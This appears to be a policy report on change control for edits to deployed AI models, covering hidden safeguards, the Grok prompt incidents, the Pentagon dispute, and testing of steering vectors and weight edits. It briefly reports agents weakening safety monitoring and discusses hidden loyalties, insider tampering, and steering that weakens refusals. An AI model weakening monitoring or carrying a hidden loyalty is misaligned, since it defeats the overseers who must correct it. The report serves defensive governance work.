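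- Section 1.5 now describes a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model.
- A footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguard is gone, because Anthropic considers it no longer relevant. (Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as people intend.)
- The word "further" is gone from the same section, to make clear that this safeguard no longer differs in kind from the others.
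- Section 7.6, on the welfare of the model, now presents its concerns as relating to the earlier version.

The footnote was in a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies without being instructed to. Anthropic had just added a safeguard that made the model less useful for some of that research, so the company's view of the modified model's alignment was worth knowing. That view still matters to anyone who used Fable 5 for such work in those first days.

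In another changelog item, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test from "max effort" to "high effort", and gave both the old and new values. It described only the new behaviour of the safeguard. Neither the changelog nor the revised Section 1.5 mentions steering vectors or that the first version was invisible to users. The cover is still dated 9 June. Someone who read Section 1.5 without the changelog would probably conclude that Fable 5 had launched with visible safeguards on all four subjects.

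The table compares the usual contents of a change record with what Anthropic has made public about the hidden safeguard and its replacement.

| Item in a change record | Changelog of 11 June | Other public sources |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The new behaviour, without the old wording | The old wording, as quoted by Willison and others |
| When the change took effect | A date for the revised card | "This week", with part of the API to follow |
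| Why Anthropic made it | No reason for the reversal | The "wrong tradeoff" statement |
| Who proposed and approved it | Nothing | An apology from an unnamed spokesperson |
| How Anthropic tested it | Nothing | Some welfare findings in Section 7.6, without figures |
| Which requests it affected | Nothing | An estimate made at launch, with no later count |

A system card's changelog is meant to track changes to the document, and Anthropic may well have a full internal record of the change to the model. Banks don't publish their change records either, but the FCA could examine them and report how often boards rejected a change. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone other than the developers of the Fable 5 safeguard approved it, or whether anyone objected.

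### Failed prototypes and the welfare findings

Anthropic's only published account of how the safeguard performed before launch is in Section 7.6, which covers model welfare, the study of whether an AI system might have experiences or interests that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic monitors its models for "apparent distress", a term that leaves open whether they feel anything.

Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, and these failures led to apparent distress. Anthropic compared the behaviour to the "answer thrashing" it had seen in an earlier model, which repeatedly wrote an answer other than the one it had been reasoning towards.

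The reasoning failures matter whatever one thinks about machine feelings. Anthropic wanted to make the model less effective at one kind of work, but its prototypes disrupted the model's reasoning. Overly strong steering or a badly trained adapter can do this, but Anthropic did not explain the cause or how it fixed the problem.

It also did not say who was using the deployed instances. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, so they are the most likely users, though outside partners are possible. If people were relying on these instances for real work, Anthropic was testing the prototypes on a live system, whereas change control usually requires testing on a separate copy.

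After the failures, Anthropic tracked distress using external markers and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. By these measures, the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the safeguard than without the safeguard. Section 7.6 gives no scores, number of conversations or margin of error for this result.

In *Fable and Mythos*, thezvi doubts the finding, mainly because it seems obvious to him that such a safeguard would distress Claude. His post also describes other tests that give a better reason for caution than this intuition. In those tests, Anthropic's emotion probes registered more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when the interviewer claimed to be from the company's model welfare team. If the distress probes are similarly sensitive to context, a reading in one setting may not hold in another.

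Even a reliable distress reading would be little help in judging the quality of the model's work. The safeguard was meant to make the model less effective, and a model can write worse code without showing any sign of distress. To judge whether the edit affected only its intended subject, a reviewer would need the model's results on ordinary programming and on research close to that subject, with and without the edit.

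Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents describing the safeguard and then interviewed them about it, in some cases with automated interviews. Mythos 5 raised various concerns. Anthropic wrote that the central ones had been resolved by launch, but did not say what they were or how they had been resolved. According to thezvi, the new concerns in the card's in-depth interviews included the welfare implications of modifying the model while it runs, along with a request that Anthropic apply its welfare process to such modifications.

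The revision may have changed the meaning of this section. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal website that summarised the card as it stood on 9 June, Anthropic did not expect to "fully resolve Claude's concerns" about the hidden safeguard. The current text applies a nearly identical caveat to the visible replacement, which Mythos 5 preferred but still had some concerns about. The summary is second-hand and confuses the hidden safeguard with the visible fallback, so only a copy of the original card could show whether the meaning changed. Either version gives the public more information about the model's view of the safeguard than about the people who authorised it.

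### Which method Anthropic used

The phrase "methods such as" did not commit Anthropic to any of the three methods named. It could have used one, combined several, or chosen different methods for different requests. If it used only prompt modification, it did not edit the model's internals, and a reviewer inside the company could have read the added text. A steering vector would have been harder to review. An adapter would have raised the further question of what to train it on, since examples of vague answers would teach a model something different from examples of code with mistakes.

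Some evidence suggests that Anthropic at least tried editing the internals. In Section 7.6, it describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which fits steering or a switchable adapter better than a reworded prompt. The reasoning failures also suggest internal edits. But software can modify a prompt at run time too, and a confusing instruction can disrupt a model's reasoning. Moreover, the failures occurred in prototypes, and Anthropic may have changed the method before launch.

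It is also unclear how much worse the affected answers were. Anthropic published the visible safeguards' measured effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts falling back to Opus 4.8. In Section 1.5, Anthropic said only that it expected the hidden safeguard to have "minimal behavioral impact" outside its target, and gave no measure of the loss within it.

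*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises the concern that an affected model might even slip a subtle bug into a researcher's code. Anthropic's original text counts against this, because it said Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". But a helpful answer can still leave out the best method, and a user who had never seen the unrestricted answer would have had trouble noticing the omission.

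Anthropic also did not publish the trigger's threshold or error rate, or say whether it kept a trigger log. It may have been able to reconstruct one. According to thezvi, customers had to let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days to use Fable 5, so the company would still have held conversations from the launch for several weeks after the reversal and could have run the trigger on them again. Its statement to users did not say how many requests were affected or offer to tell the customers who had sent them.

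## Who may make a change and who must approve it

Anthropic has not said who approved the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. At any provider, several groups could claim the authority to approve such a change, including safety staff, product staff, executives, the customers who deploy the model, and governments. Making an edit and approving it are separate powers. Two incidents at the AI company xAI show the risk of letting a change go live without a second person's approval.

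### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network X. In February 2025 users got Grok to display its instructions and found one telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, wrote on X that a former OpenAI employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that xAI had since reversed it. In his view the employee had not yet absorbed the company's culture. Perhaps so, but xAI's system still allowed one person to change the live prompt alone.

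At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, such as ones about baseball. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. This time the company had a review process for prompts, but whoever made the change bypassed it. xAI did not name the person or explain how they did it.

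Stricter review of system prompt changes evidently does little to prevent problems caused by other kinds of change. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI traced this to an update to code that ran before the model. The update had been live for 16 hours.

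Both of the earlier incidents involved system prompts, which anyone who sees them can read. Of xAI's promises, compulsory review would work best for edits to model internals, provided that software enforces it. Publication would work poorly. If the employee had used a steering vector in February, users would have found no sentence to quote, and publishing the vector would have shown them only thousands of unlabelled numbers. Monitoring would help with only some edits. People noticed the May change within hours because it affected conversations about baseball, but a concept-triggered edit with an accurate trigger would not have affected them.

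### Authority inside the provider

Product staff have a good claim to make edits because they know what customers use the model for, hear first when answers get worse, and can act quickly. But they also have deadlines and usage targets, and a team that has promised a feature for Monday is a poor judge of whether the refusal vector it wants to weaken is still needed.

Safety staff are well suited to check edits because they study misuse and look for side effects. But they also write many of the edits, and the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 was a safety measure. A safety team that reviews its own safeguard has the same conflict of interest as a product team that reviews its own feature, and it is little affected when the model gives a legitimate user a worse answer.

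A group should not approve its own work, and a second reviewer helps most when they come from a different team. Suppose each reviewer misses one harmful edit in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But reviewers who share a manager, a deadline and a set of tests may miss the same edits, in which case the second reviewer adds almost nothing.

Executives can weigh an edit against the company's contracts and public promises, which an engineer may not know about. They also answer to the board and to courts if the edit goes wrong. However, few will have time to study the test results, and they have the strongest interest in edits that protect the company. For example, when Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, it limited the help its competitors could get.

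A more serious objection to executive authority is the risk of hidden loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same work would remove some of that check. A company's leader, or a few insiders, could also train a model to appear to serve its lawful users while secretly advancing one person's interests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and governments and armed forces might adopt the later models without knowing about it.

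Nobody has shown a hidden loyalty on this scale, and one that survived years of testing and retraining would be hard to build. But the argument also applies to narrower edits. A small group could use a concept-triggered edit to make a model favour its owner on one subject or overlook one kind of wrongdoing. Grok's February prompt was a crude example, because it shielded the company's owner from criticism. An engineer who follows a chief executive's private instruction doesn't protect against this, so a senior person's approval cannot replace independent review. The rule must prevent any one person, or any group of people who all report to the same person, from editing a live model alone.

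AI agents are also starting to write changes. An agent can try hundreds of steering strengths overnight and write up the results, which makes it useful for preparing an edit. It is less suitable for taking responsibility for one, since a company cannot discipline it or call it to testify. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Agents should therefore not hold the permissions needed to release an edit. When an agent drafts one, the employee who gave it the task should count as the author and should not be allowed to approve it. A second AI agent can look for faults, but its approval should not replace a second person's, especially if both agents run on the same model and so tend to miss the same faults.

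### Customers and governments

Deployers are affected by an edit and know their own use of the model best. A bank can tell whether new refusals on legal subjects will disrupt its complaints desk, but the provider probably can't. However, thousands of deployers sharing one hosted model cannot each have a veto, because one of them would eventually block a safeguard that the others need, and some might be the people the safeguard was meant to stop. It is more workable to let each deployer refuse an edit for itself, by staying on an earlier version for a fixed period or leaving without penalty.

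Governments can claim to act for people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and they may know of threats that a company does not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The argument against government approval is that an official who can approve edits can also demand them, including edits that suit the current government. The risk is greatest when the government is also a customer, as it was in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

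### Whether Anthropic could alter Claude inside the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from supplying national security systems.

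In a memo the day before, Under Secretary Emil Michael described the department's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called such interference "reasonably likely".

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a declaration that an update to the model would need approval from both the government and the cloud company that hosts it. He also said that Anthropic had no back door or remote kill switch and that its staff could not log in to the department's systems. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) summarises the declaration, drawing on reporting by WIRED.

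The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a later, more detailed declaration by Ramasamy, which the government offered no evidence to rebut. According to the declaration, Anthropic hands over a finished model, which then stays fixed. The company cannot see the department's prompts. It also cannot patch the model as a software firm would, so it has to train a replacement. Cloud companies and the department then test the new model on prompts that resemble real work and compare the results with baselines and human answers before anyone approves it for use. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot change how the model behaves.

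The government's argument changed in Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, which no longer mentioned interference during operations and discussed only the risk in updates. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, developed this argument at the hearing on 30 July (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). He said the department can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification but cannot do that with a model, and that every update is a chance for the maker to slip in a new guardrail. He cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some legitimate prompts in 2025. The agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

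Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every frontier model is opaque and that every developer has privileged access to its own. He added that a real saboteur would promise the government anything and then carry out the sabotage, and would hardly begin with a public argument over contract terms.

The evidence favours Anthropic on the original question, since it had no means of altering Claude once the Pentagon was running it. The government's worry about updates is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with its hidden safeguard only seven weeks before the hearing. But Anthropic had disclosed that safeguard in the system card, and the government produced no evidence of anything similar in Claude Gov. The Pentagon could also test each new model and reject it.

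Two courts have since reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She reasoned that many technology suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, so this risk did not set Anthropic apart. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a different statute.

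CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticises that ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). By its account, the majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, because the statute concerns the supplier's actions, not its reasons. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the statute to cover deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. If she is right, a supplier that openly limits what its model will do for the military could get the same label as one that hides the limit, which would weaken suppliers' incentive to disclose such limits.

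Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case, Constantin reported in October (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse still treated a rehearing as likely but not settled (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Whatever the courts decide, Claude Gov shows that a deployer can have real power to approve changes. The model runs on systems that Anthropic cannot access, and each change arrives as a complete replacement, which the customer tests before using. But this also means that Anthropic could not quickly correct a dangerous fault. The arrangement requires a customer with its own secure systems and testers, which rules out most of the companies that use a hosted model.

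### Turning existing standards into rules

A provider can start from three sets of published controls, though none was designed mainly for edits to activations or individual weights.

The most general guidance is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue that US agencies and many companies use. Its control CM-3 applies the usual change-control steps to a system's configuration and requires reviewers to consider the effects on security and privacy. Each organisation sets details such as how often its change board meets, and decides which types of change the control covers. A provider could therefore follow CM-3 without ever reviewing a steering vector, if it had not included steering vectors among those types.

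CM-3 has optional additions that make it stricter. One puts security and privacy representatives on the board, and another uses software to block a change until it has the required approvals. According to CSF Tools' reference page *CM-3*, NIST recommends the representatives for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, but the software block only for high-impact ones. Given how the May change to Grok got past review, a provider should want the software block for any model with many users.

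A related control, CM-5, limits who can make changes. Its "dual authorization" option, also known as two-person control, requires two qualified people to approve and carry out any change to a chosen component. Both must be able to judge whether the change matches what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. For model edits, the skill requirement may be the hardest to meet, because a second engineer who cannot interpret the vector can confirm only that the file is the right one.

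OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, covers changes to AI models in a chapter of its AI Security Verification Standard, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. The chapter grades each requirement from level 1, the most basic, to level 3, for systems that need the most assurance. Level 1 requires an approved review of prompt templates before deployment, so the two Grok changes of early 2025 would not have met even the most basic level.

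Also at level 1, authorised staff must cryptographically sign every part of a model, including weights, configurations, adapters and safety models, and the servers must reject anything unsigned or altered. For an adapter, software condenses the file into a short code called a hash, which the approver signs with a private key. Before loading the adapter, each server recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature. If an engineer has changed even one weight since the approval, the hashes differ and the server rejects the file. But the signature proves only that someone used the key, so if the engineer who built the adapter also holds the key, the servers will accept an edit that nobody else has seen.

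The same chapter has two gaps. OWASP does not name steering vectors among the parts to be signed, although a provider could reasonably treat them as configurations. Its clearest rule on separation of duties requires someone other than the requester to authorise a run, but this applies only to fine-tuning and retraining at level 3. An engineer can make a steering vector, or change a stored fact with ROME, without starting a training run.

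Under OWASP's requirements, when a provider changes a model, its version or its routing, the deployer should reassess security before continuing to use the model in high-risk work. In the most sensitive deployments, if the provider does not give the deployer enough information to identify the model or learn of changes, the system should either stop by default or need someone's approval to continue. A bank that deploys a model must therefore decide whether to keep using it after a change, but can act only on the changes it hears about.

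RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* covers access to model weights. Its controls include encryption, role-based permissions and storage on secure servers. A fuller version of the list has 19 controls, most of them meant partly to prevent theft, and includes regular integrity checks and a central inventory of live models. None of the 19 requires a second person to approve an edit by someone who already has access. The controls would help to keep out intruders, but an insider with the right role could still change the weights. The list also does not cover a steering vector kept in a separate file.

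The table turns the most useful of these requirements into rules for model edits. The right-hand column goes further than the standards do.

| Source | Existing requirement | Rule for a model edit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Decide which types of change need control | Name steering vectors, adapters, weight edits, triggers and thresholds on the list |
| NIST | Seat security and privacy representatives on the board | Add a safety reviewer who did not work on the edit |
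| NIST | Have two qualified people approve and carry out certain changes | Give no one the permissions to release an edit alone, whatever their rank |
| OWASP | Sign every part of the model and reject unsigned files | Require signatures from two approvers, neither of them the author, for any new edit |
| OWASP | Block a model that fails validation unless a designated person overrides the block and gives reasons | Bar the author and the author's manager from overriding |
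| RAND | Restrict access to weights by role and check their integrity | Separate the permission to read weights from the permission to change them, and compare live files with the approved copies |

### A proposal for three tiers

A full board review for every adjustment would be slow, and staff would soon find ways around it. The three tiers below are an original proposal, which NIST, OWASP and RAND have not endorsed. They sort edits by their effect on users and by who stands to gain, not by the number of altered weights, because a very small edit can have a large effect.

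| Tier | Who must approve | Edits that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One reviewer other than the author | Putting an approved adapter on more servers; moving a strength or threshold within a range that testers have already covered; returning to an approved version without removing a safeguard |
| 2 | Two reviewers from separate teams, one of them responsible for safety | Any new steering vector, adapter or weight edit outside tier 3; a retrained trigger classifier; the conversion of a steering vector into weights |
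| 3 | The two tier 2 reviewers, a named executive, and someone who does not report to that executive | Edits that users are unlikely to notice; edits that deliberately make answers worse; edits that weaken a safeguard; edits about the provider, its owners, its rivals or political figures |

Golden Gate Claude, the 2024 demonstration that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most answers, would fall into tier 2 because users chose it and could see its effect. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 would fall into tier 3, as would its visible replacement, which still restricts work by rivals. An edit with the same effect as Grok's February prompt would need four approvals, and at least one approver might ask why the chatbot should ignore criticism of the company's owner.

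In tier 3, the executive's approval is required in addition to the two reviews and cannot replace either. The fourth approver could be a member of a board committee or an outside auditor with access to the test results. Companies will probably resist this requirement most, because it gives someone outside management the power to stop a product decision. Without this approver, a chief executive who controls both teams could get any edit approved, which is the situation Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

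Urgent edits need a faster approval route. If attackers have found a way to extract dangerous instructions from a model, two people from separate teams should be able to release a fix at once, even if it belongs in tier 3. The edit should then expire automatically, perhaps after 72 hours, unless the remaining approvers have agreed to keep it. Having an expiry matters more than its exact length, because it gives the people who made the edit a reason to seek full approval.

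Someone other than an edit's author should decide which tier it belongs in. Any reviewer should be able to move an edit up a tier, but nobody involved in making it should be able to move it down. Reviewers should compare each small adjustment with the last version that went through tier 2 or 3. Otherwise an engineer could double a steering strength from 2 to 4 in ten steps of 0.2, each small enough for tier 1, without anyone having approved the total change.

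A start-up with eight employees may not have separate teams to make and approve edits. It could approve on its own only the edits it tells users about and hire an outside reviewer for the rest, though this would slow it down somewhat. Larger providers have less excuse for not separating the roles, but their reviewers, like anyone else, will struggle to tell what an edit does from a list of altered numbers, so they can responsibly approve it only if tests show its effects.

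## Testing an edit before it reaches users

Reviewers who cannot read an edit have to judge it by how the edited model behaves. They need to check that the edit does what its author intended, acts only where it should, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Researchers who publish new editing methods tend to measure mainly the first of these, which is the easiest to check, though an engineer can still get it wrong.

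### Whether the edit works

A steering vector made by the standard recipe may not reliably change the behaviour it targets. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and conciseness, in each of three open models. Only 47 to 52 of the 67 vectors worked reliably, depending on the model.

A steering vector that passes tests on one version of a model may fail on another. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tried to make four models bring up 60 concepts in answer to neutral requests like "Tell a story". Steering could do this in the base versions, which had only learned to continue text. In the instruction-trained versions, the kind that companies deploy, it barely increased how often the concept came up. This cannot hold for every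 method, since Golden Gate Claude, a working assistant, talked about the bridge constantly. Reviewers should still test the exact model and serving software that users will reach, with requests that the edit's author did not write.

### How often the trigger is wrong

As an illustration, suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 200 concern the chosen concept. The trigger catches 95% of these and acts wrongly on 0.1% of the rest.

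| | Trigger acts | Trigger does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about the concept | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| All other requests | about 1,000 | about 998,800 | 999,800 |

The trigger acts about 1,190 times, and only 190 of those actions, or 16%, are correct. Other requests outnumber those about the concept by 5,000 to one, so even a 0.1% false-trigger rate produces far more wrong actions than correct ones. A reviewer who saw only that rate and the 95% detection rate would probably think the trigger excellent. Catching all 200 requests about the concept would raise the correct share only to 17%, while cutting the false-trigger rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 66%.

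Showing that a rate is that low takes a lot of testing. If a trigger makes no mistakes on n harmless requests, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A reviewer therefore needs about 3,000 requests without an error to support a claim of 0.1%, and 30,000 to support 0.01%. Lee and colleagues tested conditional steering (CAST) on 500 harmless prompts, so even a result with no errors could only have shown that the rate was below about 6,000 mistakes per million requests. The extra refusals they measured in Hermes 2 Pro correspond to about 14,000 per million.

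Detectors have improved since then. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier to read the activations of Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a second language model that read the text caught 72.7%. If the 5% rate held for the million requests above, there would be about 50,000 false triggers and 186 correct ones. The rate should be much lower on ordinary traffic than on these difficult conversations, but only a test on that traffic can show how much lower.

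The choice of test requests can also hide errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study of such classifiers for Google's models, reports that classifiers trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which are common in real use. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), Siu, Crispino and colleagues found that CAST-style triggers acted too often when the aim was to reduce bias, because the prompts about bias closely resembled the everyday instructions used for calibration. Test sets should therefore include long conversations and harmless requests close to the concept. Alfano and colleagues also labelled their conversations passage by passage, which lets a reviewer check whether a trigger switches off when the subject changes.

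False triggers affect some users more than others. A security firm would see far more of them from a cybersecurity trigger than a bakery would, and if the edit is hidden, the firm would not know why its answers had got worse. Anthropic's estimate that its hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic does not show how false triggers would be distributed among users. The trigger in the example acts on only 0.12% of requests, but it is wrong five times out of six.

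### What else changes

Even when a steering vector has its intended effect, it usually changes other behaviour too. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 steered answers per model and had another model score each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random vectors moved the scores by about 0.007.

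Some of these effects would be hard to guess. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects using only the unsteered model. For the effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Such forecasts can help a reviewer decide what to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace the test.

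#### Fluency and general ability

In Macocco and colleagues' experiments, when steering did make a base model bring up a concept, the writing often suffered. One model, steered towards carrots, kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Researchers often use perplexity to check fluency, but repetition is easy to predict, so bad text can get a good score. Across these experiments, perplexity had no correlation with fluency, while the share of different words in a text, which is simpler to compute, had a correlation of 0.81.

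Exam scores can be just as misleading. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), Si, Li and colleagues steered Mistral 7B with a vector meant to make it more truthful. Its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU stayed at 0.556, but its conversation score fell from 8.2 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale. The exam score may not have changed because a one-letter answer gives the vector little to disturb. Another steering method barely affected conversation in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, but in the 70-billion-weight version it cut the conversation score from 9.0 to 1.0, and the model stopped refusing harmful requests altogether.

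Siu and colleagues report milder damage. They applied five steering methods to three models and measured the effects on 18 sets of questions. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2% on average, but social behaviour, such as avoiding flattery, got worse by up to 76%. The damage may be milder partly because they discarded any setting that changed the model's response to ordinary instructions too much. Without that filter, side effects often more than doubled. Adding a CAST-style trigger reduced them but did not eliminate them.

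#### Safety

Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can weaken its refusals. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues used only harmless examples to build a vector that makes a model answer in JSON, a standard data format. Llama 2 answered none of 400 harmful requests before steering and 11.5% of them after. A second vector, meant to make models more willing to help with harmless requests, raised Llama 3's rate from 2% to 38.5%. Xiong and colleagues attribute these increases mainly to the first few words of an answer. A model pushed to begin with data or agreement is less likely to begin with a refusal, and it tends to continue as it started. Both vectors were always on. If a trigger switched a vector on only in certain conversations, the weakness would be limited to those conversations, including any in which the vector was switched on by mistake.

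Researchers disagree about whether a reviewer can spot a dangerous vector without running the model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering six models towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal raised the success rate of simple attacks by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. In five of the six models, most of the variation depended on how closely the vector lined up with the activation direction that represents refusal. Removing the overlapping part of the vector reduced the effect, which supports a causal link.

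Ong and colleagues, however, found no such relationship in the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model that Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues counted successful attacks, while Ong and colleagues scored refusals on a mixture of ordinary and borderline requests. Until someone settles the question, a reviewer should treat a strong overlap as a warning but should not approve an edit just because the overlap is weak.

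#### Repeated weight edits

The effects of weight edits accumulate. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) used several methods to make 1,000 edits to facts in two models. In three of the five combinations of model and method, the model's exam score fell to the level of random guessing. The edits still tested as 100% successful, and answers to closely related questions looked normal.

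Anand's most carefully tuned method, which used small adapter-style updates, left the exam score unchanged at 0.6275. But when the model had to answer from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents, its accuracy on facts that nobody had edited fell from 59% to 47%. That drop would matter far more than the exam score to a bank whose assistant consults policy documents. The test documents were deliberately contradictory, so the drop would probably be smaller in everyday use.

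Findings differ on how many edits a model can take. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), the method AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities after 100 successive medical edits, while MEMIT severely damaged the Llama models. Anand found the reverse in a Qwen model after 1,000 edits. MEMIT lowered its exam score only a little, while AlphaEdit reduced it to guessing. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), both methods did serious damage when the researchers changed thousands of facts at once.

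Newer methods seem to withstand more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports scores close to the original model's on most tasks after 10,000 edits, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that general ability was largely preserved over as many as 20,000. But in one experiment in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), every method compared eventually declined, some sooner than others. A limit found for one model cannot be assumed for another. The provider has to count the edits since the last full test and test the model with all of them in place.

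### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version had passed review, but it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a model update that was too sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. The offline evaluations, which test a model before any user sees it, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to rely on the evaluation and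 A/B test results.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a post by chief executive Sam Altman saying that free users got the old model back first.

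OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an opt-in trial phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

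OpenAI's change was a training update that affected the model's behaviour with everybody, and users noticed within days. But three of the failures could easily recur with a concept-triggered edit, which users are less likely to notice. First, the tests did not cover the behaviour that went wrong. Second, OpenAI had tested several changes separately and each looked beneficial, but it now thinks that together they may have made the model flatter users. Two steering vectors that pass review separately could interact in the same way. Third, users' approval was a poor measure of quality, and it would be even worse for an edit that withholds help.

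### A review sequence

The sequence below is a proposal. Its stopping rules are examples, and a provider would set its own numbers. Reviewers should write the rules down before they see any results.

| Stage | What happens | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Reviewers run the edited model on requests about the concept, harmless requests close to it, and ordinary work | The trigger acts on any of 30,000 ordinary requests |
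| Comparison | The edited and unedited models answer the same requests, and people judge the answers without knowing which is which | The edited model gives more harmful answers, or is clearly worse at unrelated work |
| Rollback rehearsal | Engineers remove the edit from a test copy and time themselves | Removal takes longer than the agreed limit, or the model does not return to its earlier behaviour |
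| Small release | The edit goes live for 1% of traffic | The trigger acts more than twice as often as expected, or an expert tester's objection remains unresolved |
| Wider release | The share rises to 10% and then to everyone | Any earlier rule applies |

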